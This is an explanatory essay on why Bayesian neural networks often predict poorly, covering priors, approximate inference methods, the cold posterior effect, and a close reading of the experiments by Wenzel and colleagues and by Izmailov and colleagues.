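# Does the prior or the approximate inference explain poor results from Bayesian neural networks?

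## What can go wrong in a Bayesian neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Ordinary training starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent on small batches of data until the network gives high probability to the correct answers in its training set. The result is one setting of the weights, which the network uses for every later prediction. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over the weights, and it predicts by averaging over many settings, each weighted by its probability given the data. David MacKay and Radford Neal popularised the idea in the 1990s. It is attractive because a large network can fit the same training data in many ways. These fits give different predictions for unfamiliar inputs, and the size of the differences is a reasonable measure of how uncertain the prediction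 should be.

Bayesian neural networks have often predicted worse than networks trained in the ordinary way. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the assumptions behind the posterior distribution over weights or the approximations used in place of computing it exactly.

### Bayes' rule for weights

Write w for the full list of weights and D for the training data. The prior, p(w), is the distribution over weights before any data come in; most work uses an independent Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the observed labels if the weights are w. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

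p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator, known as the evidence, is a single number that makes the posterior integrate to one:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

For a new input x, the prediction is an average over the posterior. This average is the posterior predictive:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In classification, standard training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, and a Gaussian prior adds weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. A conventional network trained with weight decay therefore sits near a peak of the same posterior that a Bayesian neural network averages over. As Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) note in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, finding a peak is not Bayesian in itself, because it involves no averaging over the posterior.

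In a space with many dimensions, most of a distribution's probability lies away from its peak. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (Chang, 2021) describes the Gaussian case, where typical draws fall in a thin "soap-bubble" far from the centre. A prior that does no harm at the peak can therefore do a lot of harm to the average over the whole distribution.

Nobody can compute these integrals exactly for a network of useful size, so everyone who uses a Bayesian neural network uses some form of approximate inference. The network is a nonlinear function of its weights, so the integrals have no closed form. Evaluating them on a grid would take far too much computation. A ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has 11.2 million weights in the comparisons that Sommer and Rügamer (2026) collect in *Position*. A grid with only ten values per weight would have 10 to the power 11.2 million points, and each point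 would need a pass through the whole dataset. The posterior also has many separate peaks, or modes, so describing one region well gives little information about the rest.

### The main approximations

Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws approximate samples from the posterior. MCMC is a random walk that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its probability. It uses only ratios of probabilities, so it does not need the evidence. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) uses a version that simulates Langevin dynamics, the motion of a particle under friction and random kicks. At each step, it estimates the slope of the log posterior from a small batch of data, updates a momentum, adds Gaussian noise and moves the weights. Without the noise, the plainest form of this algorithm is stochastic gradient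 descent with momentum. The method takes little compute, but the samples come from a slightly wrong distribution because the batch gradient is an estimate and the steps are finite.

Each iteration of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws a random momentum, follows the resulting trajectory across the posterior for many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that corrects for the numerical error along the way. HMC is exact with infinite running time. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) describes HMC and its self-tuning variant, the No-U-Turn Sampler, as the gold standard for sampling in high dimensions. However, every small step requires a pass through the full dataset to compute the gradient.

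Mean-field variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It takes a simple distribution q(w), usually a separate Gaussian for each weight with its own mean and variance, and adjusts these until q is as close as possible to the posterior. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is zero only when they match. The posterior is unknown, so the optimiser works on the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

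ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The first term rewards weights that fit the data, and the second penalises q for differing from the prior. The ELBO and the divergence from q to the posterior add up to log p(D), which does not depend on q, so raising the ELBO brings q closer to the posterior. This method needs only twice as many parameters as ordinary training. But a product of separate Gaussians cannot represent correlations between weights, and in practice it fits only one mode.

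The Laplace approximation starts from a network trained in the ordinary way and centers a Gaussian on its weights. The local curvature of the log posterior sets the Gaussian's spread, which is narrower in directions where the posterior falls more steeply. The full curvature matrix of a network with 11.2 million weights would have more than 10^14 entries, so practitioners keep only its diagonal or some of its blocks. Many also replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights when they make predictions. Like the mean-field method, the Laplace approximation describes only one mode of the posterior.

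A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, perhaps ten, trained independently from different random starting weights. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed it in 2017 as an essentially non-Bayesian technique, and Sommer and Rügamer consider it a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. Even so, Arbel and colleagues report that ensembles typically outperform carefully designed Bayesian methods. The usual explanation is that networks with different starting weights reach different modes of the posterior, so the functions they compute differ more than those of networks sampled around one mode.

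### What counts as poor performance

Accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the network labels correctly, is the simplest measure. The first complaint about Bayesian neural networks is usually that the Bayesian average is less accurate than a single conventional network, even though it takes many times more computation.

Negative log-likelihood also takes account of the predicted probabilities. For each held-out example, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label, and lower is better. A model that gives the true label 90% scores about 0.105, while one that gives it 1% scores about 4.6, so one confident mistake adds about as much to the total as 44 good predictions. The Brier score uses the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome, and it penalizes confident mistakes less heavily.

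Of the predictions that a calibrated model makes with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Arbel and colleagues point out that a classifier can get a perfect score of zero by ignoring its input and always outputting the overall class frequencies. Expected calibration error should therefore be read alongside accuracy or negative log-likelihood.

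A Bayesian neural network can also be overconfident away from its training data. Matthias Hein and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks built from the common ReLU unit become arbitrarily confident as one scales up an input. Averaging over weights ought to reduce this overconfidence, and people often use Bayesian methods for that reason, but approximate inference can prevent the improvement. Chang notes that mean-field inference fails to give calibrated uncertainty in the gaps between separate clusters of training points, where the model has seen no data and should be unsure.

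These measures can give conflicting results. In Arbel and colleagues' survey, Bayesian methods beat single networks fairly consistently on calibration, often on negative log-likelihood, and only sometimes on accuracy. A claim that Bayesian neural networks perform poorly needs to include the metric and the method used for comparison, since a single conventional network is easier to beat than an ensemble of ten.

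### Temperature

Most of the argument has run through a single number, the temperature T, which sharpens or spreads the posterior. A cold posterior raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T, with T below 1:

p_cold(w) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

A tempered posterior raises only the likelihood:

p_tempered(w) ∝ p(D | w)^(1/T) p(w)

At T = 1, the cold and tempered posteriors both equal the Bayesian posterior. Some writers, including Arbel and colleagues, call both "tempered". Samplers usually target the cold posterior. Variational inference uses the tempered posterior, which corresponds to multiplying the KL term of the ELBO by T.

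An example with one weight shows the difference. Suppose the prior on w is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and there are four observations with average m, each equal to w plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The arithmetic is simplest with precision, which is one divided by the variance. The prior contributes a precision of 1 and the data contribute 4. The posterior precision is their sum, 5, and the posterior mean is m times the data's share of that sum, or 4m/5. At T = 0.1, raising a term to the power 1/T multiplies its precision by ten.

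| Posterior | Precision (prior + data) | Variance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, T = 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 m |
| Cold, T = 0.1 | 10 + 40 = 50 | 0.02 | 0.8 m |
| Tempered, T = 0.1 | 1 + 40 = 41 | about 0.024 | about 0.976 m |

The cold posterior has the same centre as the Bayesian posterior and a tenth of the variance. The tempered posterior is nearly as narrow, but its centre is most of the way to the data average, because tempering makes the data outweigh the prior by forty to one. As T falls to zero, the cold posterior collapses onto the Bayesian posterior's peak, which is the optimum for training with weight decay, and the tempered posterior collapses onto the best fit to the data with no prior.

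Cold and tempered posteriors both overcount the evidence. At T = 0.1, each of the four observations counts ten times. The cold posterior also shrinks the prior variance from 1 to 0.1. With a Gaussian prior, a cold posterior is therefore the same as a tempered posterior with a narrower prior. *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* (Aitchison, 2020) sets out this equivalence. An experiment that cools the posterior also changes the prior, so a gain from cooling may come from overcounting the evidence or from the narrower prior.

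The cold posterior effect is the finding that Bayesian neural networks predict held-out data best at some temperature T below 1. Wenzel and colleagues named it in 2020, when they found it in image and text classifiers.

### A test, and what it can settle

Wenzel and colleagues reasoned that when a Bayesian neural network predicts badly at T = 1, the problem must lie in the inference, the prior or the likelihood. Researchers can test the inference by computing the posterior as exactly as possible, however much computation that takes, and checking the predictions at T = 1. If the predictions are good, the model was sound and the less exact approximation caused the poor results. If they are still bad, the prior or the likelihood must be wrong, and better approximation will not help. To find out which of those two is wrong, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed.

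The logic leans on the claim that T = 1 is best when the model is right. This is a theorem, but a narrower one than people sometimes suppose. Imagine drawing weights from the prior, generating a dataset D and a new label y from the likelihood with those weights, and repeating this many times. Take any other rule for predicting y from D, and call its predictions r(y | D). On average, the log score of the posterior predictive exceeds that of the other rule by

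E_D [ KL( p(y | D) ‖ r(y | D) ) ]

which is never negative. No other rule, at any temperature, does better on average. The guarantee covers an average over weights drawn from the prior, with labels drawn from the likelihood. It does not cover any particular dataset.

The one-weight example makes the gap visible. Fix the true weight at some value w₀ and ask which T gives the best expected log score on a new observation. Cooling leaves the posterior mean at 0.8 m and changes only the variance, 0.2 T, and the score is best when this variance equals the mean squared error of 0.8 m as an estimate of w₀. That error is 0.16 from noise in the data plus 0.04 w₀² from the pull towards zero. So the best temperature is

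T = 0.8 + 0.2 w₀²

If the true weight w₀ is 0, the best temperature is T = 0.8, which gives a slightly cold posterior. If w₀ is 3, which is very unlikely under the prior, the best T is 2.6. When w₀ is drawn from the prior, w₀² averages 1 and the best T on average is exactly 1.

Simulations agree with the theorem. Aitchison generated 50 points from a known Gaussian process (a kind of distribution over functions) and found that the untempered posterior performed best for both regression and classification. Wenzel and colleagues got the same result for small networks on synthetic data drawn from the prior. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, also tested models that assumed the wrong noise level. Their data had label noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best temperature was 1 when the model assumed 0.1, below 1 when it assumed 1, and above 1 when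 it assumed 0.01. So when a likelihood allows for too much noise, we should expect the best temperature to be below 1.

The exact posterior can predict worse than an approximation even in a textbook problem. In *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?*, Yao (2020) simulated a linear regression with 100 observations and 20 coefficients and sampled its posterior almost exactly. A variational approximation that was too narrow by the usual diagnostics had a better log score on new data. This doesn't contradict the theorem if the coefficients were not typical draws from the prior. But it shows that an inaccurate approximation can do better by accident, by acting as a sort of extra prior. Good predictions from a rough method are therefore weak evidence that the method is close to the posterior.

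Nobody believes that a network with random Gaussian weights generated the labels of real photographs, so the theorem guarantees nothing for real data. But this doesn't explain the size or direction of the cold posterior effect. Statisticians who worry that their model is wrong usually raise the temperature, which gives the data less weight. In ordinary models, the temperature also soon stops mattering as the sample grows. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, raised the likelihood in a simple Gaussian model to powers between 0.01 and 100, over 1,000 simulated datasets. Once the sample was moderately large, predictions were almost equally good over a broad range of powers. They also proved a general version of this result, which holds even when the model is wrong. The proof assumes that the posterior concentrates around one best parameter value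 as data accumulate, and they note that Bayesian neural networks never meet this assumption. These networks have more weights than examples, so a lot of posterior uncertainty remains after training, and temperature can still affect predictions.

### Why the test is hard to run

The test requires a near-exact posterior, which is hard to confirm. Sommer and Rügamer, who favor sampling, concede that no one can guarantee convergence for a high-dimensional network on a realistic budget. A sampler may explore one mode thoroughly and never reach the others. The standard checks, which test whether the weights of separate chains agree, fail here. Swapping two hidden units, for instance, changes the weights but not the function, so two chains can have very different weights and make identical predictions. Comparing predictions is better, but Sommer and Rügamer warn that it can also mislead.

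Samplers that take shortcuts to save computation make it harder to identify the cause of a poor result. Yao complained that readers of the 2020 experiments could not tell whether to attribute the results to "Thomas Bayes, or to Paul Langevin", since the Langevin sampler left out the accept-or-reject correction. Yao doubted that HMC would settle the question, because it would hardly move between modes in a network like a ResNet. Restoring the correction is also difficult because it rejects most proposals in high dimensions. Sommer and Rügamer argue that the bias from leaving it out is usually smaller than the error from poor starting points and too few samples.

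Good results are also ambiguous, because modern samplers save time by starting their chains at networks found by ordinary training. Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling then takes about as long as the initial training, where it once took 10 or 100 times as long. This has made sampling practical for networks with tens of millions of weights. But a short chain may describe only the area around good conventional solutions rather than the whole posterior, and its success may come partly from its starting point. To conclude from such a result that the prior is not at fault, researchers have to show that the chains would have reached the same region had they started elsewhere.

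### The positions

Poor results from Bayesian neural networks have four proposed explanations. The first is that the prior is bad. Wenzel and colleagues suspected that independent Gaussians on the weights imply an implausible distribution over functions. The second is that the approximation is bad, and that a posterior with the standard prior predicts well if it is sampled properly. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) supports this with experiments in which sampling under standard normal priors beat the Laplace approximation, mean-field inference and deep ensembles, using about 25% more computation than the ensembles. The third, Aitchison's view, is that the likelihood is bad because benchmark labels are much cleaner than the standard likelihood assumes. The fourth is that the causes interact, so the effect of a prior or a temperature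 depends on the inference method. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) found that the strength of the cold posterior effect varied widely between approximations but hardly at all between simple priors.

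## Stochastic gradient sampling and the case against the prior

In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues ran this test on two networks of practical size, one for images and one for text. They sampled each posterior as carefully as they could and found that it predicted worse than ordinary training. They then tried to show that their sampler was not the reason, which left the prior as the main possible cause. This case against the prior rests largely on elimination, so it depends on how well they ruled out the sampler, and several of their tests were weaker than they first appear.

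### How the sampler works

The sampler treats the posterior as a landscape. The height at each setting of the weights is the energy

U(w) = − Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) − log p(w)

which is low where the weights fit the training labels and have high prior probability. The posterior at temperature T is proportional to exp(−U(w)/T). A particle that moves over this landscape by Langevin dynamics spends time in each region in exactly that proportion. It has a position w (the weights) and a momentum m:

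dw = M⁻¹ m dt

dm = −∇U(w) dt − γ m dt + √(2γT) M^(1/2) dW

Here γ is the friction, M is a matrix of masses, and dW is continuous random noise. Friction removes energy and the noise adds it back, with the factor √(2γT) balancing the two at the chosen temperature T. Any positive friction leads to the same long-run distribution, though some values reach it faster.

A computer has to take steps of some finite size h, and it can't afford to go through all n training examples at every step. So the sampler estimates the gradient from a small batch:

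m ← (1 − hγ) m − h n ∇G(w) + √(2γhT) M^(1/2) R

w ← w + h M⁻¹ m

∇G(w) is the batch's estimate of the gradient of U divided by n, and R is fresh Gaussian noise. A learning rate ℓ and momentum decay β in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) correspond to h = √(ℓ/n) and γ = (1 − β)√(n/ℓ). In the image experiments ℓ was 0.1 and β was 0.98. Before any adjustment for mass, the noise added to each momentum at a full-sized step therefore has a standard deviation of 0.2 at T = 1 and 0.002 at T = 0.0001, so the algorithm is very nearly SGD at the lowest temperatures.

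The sampler has two devices to reduce the errors from finite steps and batch gradients. The first is preconditioning. Gradients are much larger in some layers than in others, so a step small enough for those layers hardly moves the rest. The mass matrix M corrects for this with one number per group of weights, such as the weights or the biases of a single layer. Once per epoch (a pass through the training data), the algorithm estimates these numbers from 32 batches while holding the weights fixed, then keeps the numbers unchanged until the next epoch. If the masses changed continually with the weights, the dynamics would need a correction term that takes a lot of computation to keep the right long-run distribution. Li and colleagues derived that term in 2016 but left it out in practice.

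The second technique, from Zhang and colleagues, varies the step size in cycles. In each 50-epoch cycle, h falls from a large value to zero along a cosine curve, then jumps back up for the next one. Large steps move the sampler far but simulate the equations inaccurately, so the sampler keeps only the network from the end of each cycle, when the steps are tiny. One run on image data lasted 1,500 epochs, discarded the first 150 and produced an ensemble of 27 networks. The SGD baseline needed 200 epochs.

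### What cooling did

The image model was ResNet-20, a small residual network, trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. The prior, N(0, I), gave every weight an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. At T = 1 the ensemble classified 88.2% of test images correctly, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained with SGD, so it made about 50% more errors. Accuracy and negative log-likelihood both improved markedly once T fell below 1/10. The gain lasted down to T = 0.0001, where the ensemble beat both the single SGD network and the ensemble at T = 1. The Brier score and calibration error improved too. At T = 0.0001 each image counts as if it appeared ten thousand times, and the ensemble's 27 networks are close to 27 ordinary trained networks.

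The text model was a CNN-LSTM (convolutional layers followed by a recurrent layer that reads in sequence), trained on 20,000 IMDB film reviews to label reviews as positive or negative. It did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

The SGD baselines differed from the samplers in more than the lack of averaging. The text baseline started to overfit after about ten epochs, so Wenzel and colleagues reported its best test score from any epoch. This favors SGD but doesn't affect the comparison between temperatures. The image baseline used a weight decay coefficient of 0.002, at least a hundred times stronger than the decay an N(0, I) prior implies for 50,000 examples. The baseline that scored 92.2% therefore had, in effect, a much tighter prior than the model that scored 88.2%.

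The effect has since appeared in reinforcement learning. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested Bayesian Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the long-run reward of each action, on miniature Atari games. Across five temperatures and 50 random seeds, agents with colder posteriors scored higher. This is a little surprising, because an agent learning by trial and error starts with very little data and should benefit from accurate estimates of its uncertainty.

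### Earlier papers had already cooled their posteriors

Many researchers cooled their posteriors before 2020, some without knowing it. Wenzel and colleagues worked out the temperatures actually used in earlier papers that sampled neural network posteriors. Li and colleagues (2016) used T = 1/√n because of a mistake in their code. The original code of Zhang and colleagues (2020) also cooled the posterior by accident, to T = 1/√50,000, or about 0.0045, and they added a study of temperature in a revision. Heek and Kalchbrenner (2020) counted each example five times because they treated randomly altered copies of an image as extra data, which makes T = 1/5. Leimkuhler and colleagues (2019) used temperatures below 0.001.

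Papers on variational inference had done much the same thing by shrinking the KL term of the ELBO. One group multiplied it by 1/2 or 1/10 in 2018, and another by 1/5 or 1/10 in 2019. Ashukha and colleagues (2020) used multipliers as low as 0.00001. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1.

I would not be surprised by accidental cooling, given that a bug that improves the results is easy to miss.

 

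These papers show how common the effect was but provide little evidence about its cause, because most used the same N(0, I) prior and all approximated the posterior.

### Was the sampler accurate?

Wenzel and colleagues introduced two checks that nobody had used with stochastic gradient samplers before. Both read the temperature of the simulation and compare it with the target. The kinetic temperature comes from the momenta:

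T_K = mᵀ M⁻¹ m / d

where d is the number of weights in the group under test. At T = 1, an accurate simulation gives the momenta a Gaussian distribution with covariance M, so the sampling distribution of T_K is known exactly, and 99% of readings should fall inside a range that one can calculate. The configurational temperature comes from the weights:

T_C = w · ∇U(w) / d

Integration by parts shows that the configurational temperature averages T when w follows the distribution exp(−U/T). Its spread is unknown, so it has no equivalent of the 99% range for the kinetic temperature.

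They ran both checks at T = 1 with each device switched on and off.

| Network | Preconditioning | Step-size cycles | Kinetic readings in the 99% range | Average configurational temperature | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 0.94 | 88.2% |
| ResNet-20 | no | yes | 97.7% | 1.02 | 88.5% |
| ResNet-20 | yes | no | 90.5% | 1.23 | 88.0% |
| ResNet-20 | no | no | 67.6% | 1.70 | 86.9% |
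| CNN-LSTM | yes | yes | 95.4% | 0.99 | 82.0% |
| CNN-LSTM | no | yes | 76.1% | 1.01 | 51.3% |
| CNN-LSTM | yes | no | 49.0% | 0.99 | 74.5% |
| CNN-LSTM | no | no | 38.4% | 1.01 | 50.0% |

The full sampler does best on the kinetic check for both networks, and Wenzel and colleagues concluded with "reasonably high confidence" that poor simulation was not the problem. The ResNet rows partly support this conclusion. Accuracy stayed between 86.9% and 88.5% however bad the simulation was, so such simulation errors can't account for a four-point gap.

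The configurational check is much less convincing. In the last row, the text classifier does no better than chance and most of its kinetic readings are out of range, yet its configurational temperature is almost perfect. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) later found that configurational readings are also noisier than kinetic ones. At low temperatures they can fall below zero, because batch noise is much larger than the noise the sampler adds on purpose.

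Neither check can detect a chain that is stuck. The kinetic temperature depends on the momenta, which at full step size decorrelate in about 50 steps, or roughly an eighth of an epoch, while the weights may need much longer to move between regions of the posterior. The configurational identity also holds for a chain that has settled in a single valley and never leaves it. In *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?*, Yao thought that running several chains and checking whether they mixed would have been a more obvious and probably stronger test. Andrew Gelman, the statistician whose blog carried the post, added that when a posterior has many modes, the posterior a computer produces may differ from the one the model defines.

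Wenzel and colleagues next compared the sampler with HMC. They drew a small network from a prior, used it to label 100 random points in three classes, and sampled the posterior with both methods. Since the prior and likelihood were correct by construction, T = 1 had to be best on average, and any cold posterior effect would have come from the sampler. Both methods did best at T = 1 and gave very similar predictions.

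This is good evidence that leaving out the accept-or-reject step does little harm in a tiny network. The networks had one to three layers of ten units, so the largest had 313 weights, against about 270,000 for ResNet-20. The runs used the full dataset at every step, which removed batch noise. They also used a different prior, because N(0, I) produced datasets in which nearly every point had the same label. The task was almost pure noise, which left little room for the two samplers' results to differ. Guessing each of three classes with equal probability gives a negative log-likelihood of 1.099, and the results Wenzel and colleagues plotted all lie between about 1.07 and 1.11.

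Even here, HMC's convergence checks deteriorated at temperatures below 0.05 for networks with two or three layers, where the 2,500 samples it kept were equivalent to as few as 189 independent ones. The checks were fine for temperatures from 0.05 to 1. Yao thought the same plots showed an obvious discrepancy between the two samplers at those depths. Matt Graham, in reading notes on the paper, doubted that the result would carry over to realistic models. Graham also pointed out that the weights that generated the data are an exact draw from the posterior, so starting the chains there would have removed any worry about the starting point.

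A later objection concerns the accept-or-reject step, which compares the probability of a move with the probability of the reverse move. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) recounts a 2021 argument by Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin that samplers of this family effectively have an acceptance probability of zero, because the discretised dynamics cannot produce the reverse path. This formal failing doesn't by itself mean that the samples are far off. The 2025 paper also gives some practical evidence that the standard sampler can be improved, since a modified sampler beat it on CIFAR-10 and four related test sets at every temperature tried. However, the improvement also held for cold posteriors and doesn't explain why cooling helps.

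To test the effect of batch noise, Wenzel and colleagues repeated the image experiment with batches of 32, 64, 128 and 256, and the text experiment with batches of 16 to 128. The best temperature was below 1 every time. For both networks, the smallest batches gave the best negative log-likelihood, even though their gradients are the noisiest. If batch noise were harming the predictions, one would expect the smallest batches to do worst. But even the largest image batch was only about half a percent of the training set, so this trend doesn't establish what would happen with exact gradients.

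They also considered whether 27 networks were simply too few. A warm posterior contains more varied networks than a cold one, so its average takes more samples to settle down. The expected test loss of an ensemble of S networks has the form

C(S) = C(∞) + a₁/S + a₂/S² + …

and fitting this curve gives an estimate of the loss with unlimited samples. For ResNet-20 at T = 1 the estimate was 0.341, compared with 0.358 for the ensemble they had. More sampling would help, but nowhere near enough to make T = 1 competitive. The extrapolation removes the error from having few samples. It doesn't remove the error from sampling the wrong distribution, and Yao complained that the two had been run together.

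In a final test, they trained a network with SGD, ran the sampler for a long time from that solution, and then switched back to SGD. The network recovered its original accuracy, which they took to mean that sampling doesn't destroy the good starting point that SGD relies on.

### The likelihood, and the change between versions

The likelihood got less attention than the prior. Wenzel and colleagues thought it was an unlikely cause because SGD uses the same likelihood and works well. But the same reasoning would make the prior an unlikely cause too, since SGD with weight decay uses a Gaussian prior and also works well.

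They did test one version of this concern. Image classifiers are usually trained on randomly flipped and cropped images, with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using statistics from the current batch. Either technique means the sampler no longer uses a proper likelihood. So they trained a ResNet-20 without augmentation and with a form of normalisation that doesn't depend on the batch. Accuracy was still slightly higher at the cold temperature T = 0.0193 (87.8%) than at T = 1 (87.1%), but the negative log-likelihood was almost the same (0.393 against 0.392).

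They called this result "slightly inconclusive" and relied on the text classifier, which had a clean likelihood to begin with and still showed the effect. The main text gives this verdict in one sentence without the numbers, and the plot is in the appendix of the ICML version. After other experiments had traced much of the effect to data augmentation, critics found the plot and used it as evidence against the paper's conclusion.

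The preprint came out in February 2020 and the ICML version later that year, with much the same core argument. Yao's comments on the preprint cover the same HMC comparison, ensemble-size analysis and discussion of the likelihood. The ICML version adds a reply to Wilson and Izmailov, who had responded to the preprint in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020). They argued that tempering is compatible with Bayesian principles, partly because a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model whose likelihood is p(y | x, w)^(1/T).

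In the ICML version, Wenzel and colleagues call this argument wrong because the new probabilities don't sum to one. Take two classes and T = 0.5, so that each probability is squared. Predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, which sum to 0.82, while 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.25 and 0.25, which sum to 0.5. The sum depends on the weights, so it can't be dropped as a constant. Dividing by it gives a proper likelihood, but the resulting posterior is not the cold posterior. Wenzel and colleagues found one repair for classification, assigning the missing probability to an extra class that can never occur. They rejected it as un-Bayesian because the modeler knows in advance that this class is impossible.

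*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), extending a 2021 result by Zeno and colleagues, showed that a tempered posterior is always a proper posterior if both the likelihood and the prior may change. For classification, this means dividing each label's tempered probability by the sum over all labels and multiplying the prior by the same sum for each training image. The new prior depends on the training images, though not on their labels, and it favours weights that classify those images confidently. We can therefore describe the same tempered posterior as a changed likelihood, or as a changed prior with a normalised likelihood, so a gain from cooling does not by itself show whether the likelihood or the prior caused the poor results.

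### The evidence against the prior

The most direct evidence against the N(0, I) prior comes from the networks it generates. Wenzel and colleagues drew weights for ResNet-20 from the prior and computed the network's predictions for all the CIFAR-10 training images. Each sampled network put most of its probability on the same few classes for every image. Those classes varied between draws, and the average prediction over 100 draws was close to uniform. The prior therefore strongly favours networks whose predictions barely depend on the image. Scaling each layer's variance according to its number of inputs, as is usual when initialising a network, didn't fix this, and neither did shrinking the biases almost to zero.

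A strange prior does harm only if the data can't outweigh it, which may well be the case here. Fifty thousand labels from ten classes carry at most 50,000 × ln 10, or about 115,000 nats of information (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). The network has about 270,000 weights, so that is less than half a nat per weight, and the prior must determine a great deal. But draws from the prior show what networks look like before training, and the labels rule out nearly all of those networks. The experiment therefore shows that the prior is a poor description of anyone's beliefs about image classifiers, but not that it causes the bad predictions at T = 1.

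Changing the width of the prior did not help either. Wenzel and colleagues tried variances of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and the best temperature was well below 1 for all of them. With a variance of 0.001, predictions were poor at every temperature. This range includes priors about as tight as the one implied by the SGD baseline's weight decay, which corresponds to a variance between 0.005 and 0.01. The layer-scaled prior did worse overall than N(0, I) and still showed the effect.

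Graham thought the experiments should have tempered the likelihood and the prior separately, and suspected that the change to the prior caused most of the gain from cooling. Graham's reason was that raising a classification likelihood to a high power hardly changes the shape of its curve and mainly shifts it sideways. The shape does stay nearly the same, but the shift is large. At T = 1, the likelihood of a single label reaches half its maximum when the network gives that label a probability of 0.5. At T = 0.0001, the network has to give it 0.99993. Cooling therefore requires near certainty about every training label, and without the separate experiments we can't tell how much of the gain comes from that requirement.

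Two other experiments give less direct evidence about the prior. The likelihood has one term per example and the prior has only one, so the prior should matter most when data are scarce. Wenzel and colleagues reduced the training sets and compared the T = 1 posterior with SGD run on the same energy function. On IMDB the posterior got worse quickly, as expected if the prior is bad. On CIFAR-10 it degraded gradually, while the negative log-likelihood of SGD became much worse. They found the results inconclusive but thought the experiments "somewhat implicate the prior".

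They also trained plain fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with one to four layers and 32 to 256 units per layer. The best temperature fell as the networks got deeper and wider. This is consistent with a Gaussian prior on each weight doing more harm as the number of weights grows. It is equally consistent with poor sampling, since larger posteriors are harder to explore and the small HMC runs had already had more trouble with deeper networks.

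Wenzel and colleagues concluded that the prior is implicated but may not be the only cause, and that rescaling it does not fix the problem. The first commenter under Yao's post thought they had clearly shown that their prior was bad. Researchers had known since the 1990s, the commenter said, that using one scale for all layers works badly even with a single hidden layer. The remedy from that period was to give each layer's scale its own prior and estimate it from the data, but Wenzel and colleagues had tested only fixed scales. Yao gave an example from regression of a prior that suits a point estimate better than a posterior average. The lasso is a popular penalty for point estimates, but its Bayesian version does worse than the horseshoe, a prior with heavier tails and more mass near zero. Changing the temperature cannot turn the lasso prior into the horseshoe. The architectures and training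 tricks of deep learning were likewise tuned on point estimates, and nobody had checked whether they suit a posterior average.

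## Full-batch sampling and the case for the exact posterior

Wenzel and colleagues had compared their sampler with HMC only on networks of at most 313 weights. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used 512 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, to run HMC on the networks where Wenzel's group had found the cold posterior effect. At T = 1 and with a plain Gaussian prior, the posterior predicted better than both ordinary training and a deep ensemble. If their samples represent the posterior, a Gaussian prior doesn't necessarily make a Bayesian neural network predict poorly.

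### How HMC draws a sample

HMC moves a particle over the same energy landscape U(w) as the Langevin sampler, but with no friction or noise along the way. Each iteration draws a fresh momentum m from a standard Gaussian. The total energy is

H(w, m) = U(w) + ½‖m‖²

and a perfectly simulated particle would keep H constant. The computer approximates the motion with "leapfrog" steps of size Δ:

m ← m − (Δ/2) ∇U(w)

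w ← w + Δ m

m ← m − (Δ/2) ∇U(w)

After many such steps the particle is at (w′, m′). The sampler moves there with probability

min(1, exp(H(w, m) − H(w′, m′)))

and otherwise stays at w. Finite steps make H drift, and this accept-or-reject rule corrects exactly for the drift.

Someone also has to decide how far to follow the particle. A short trajectory ends close to where it started, so successive samples are near copies of each other. If the posterior were a Gaussian with standard deviation α in every direction, each weight would swing like a pendulum:

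w(t) = w(0) cos(t/α) + α m(0) sin(t/α)

At t = πα/2 the cosine is zero and w equals α m(0), a draw that does not depend on the starting point. Izmailov and colleagues used this length, with α set to the standard deviation of the prior. They later found that most individual weights varied about as much under the posterior as under the prior, which supports the choice even though a neural network's posterior is not Gaussian.

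For the image networks the prior variance was 1/5, so the trajectory length was about 0.70. With a step size of 0.00001, each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps, and each step required a gradient over the full training set. Earlier HMC studies of neural networks had generally used no more than 100 steps per sample.

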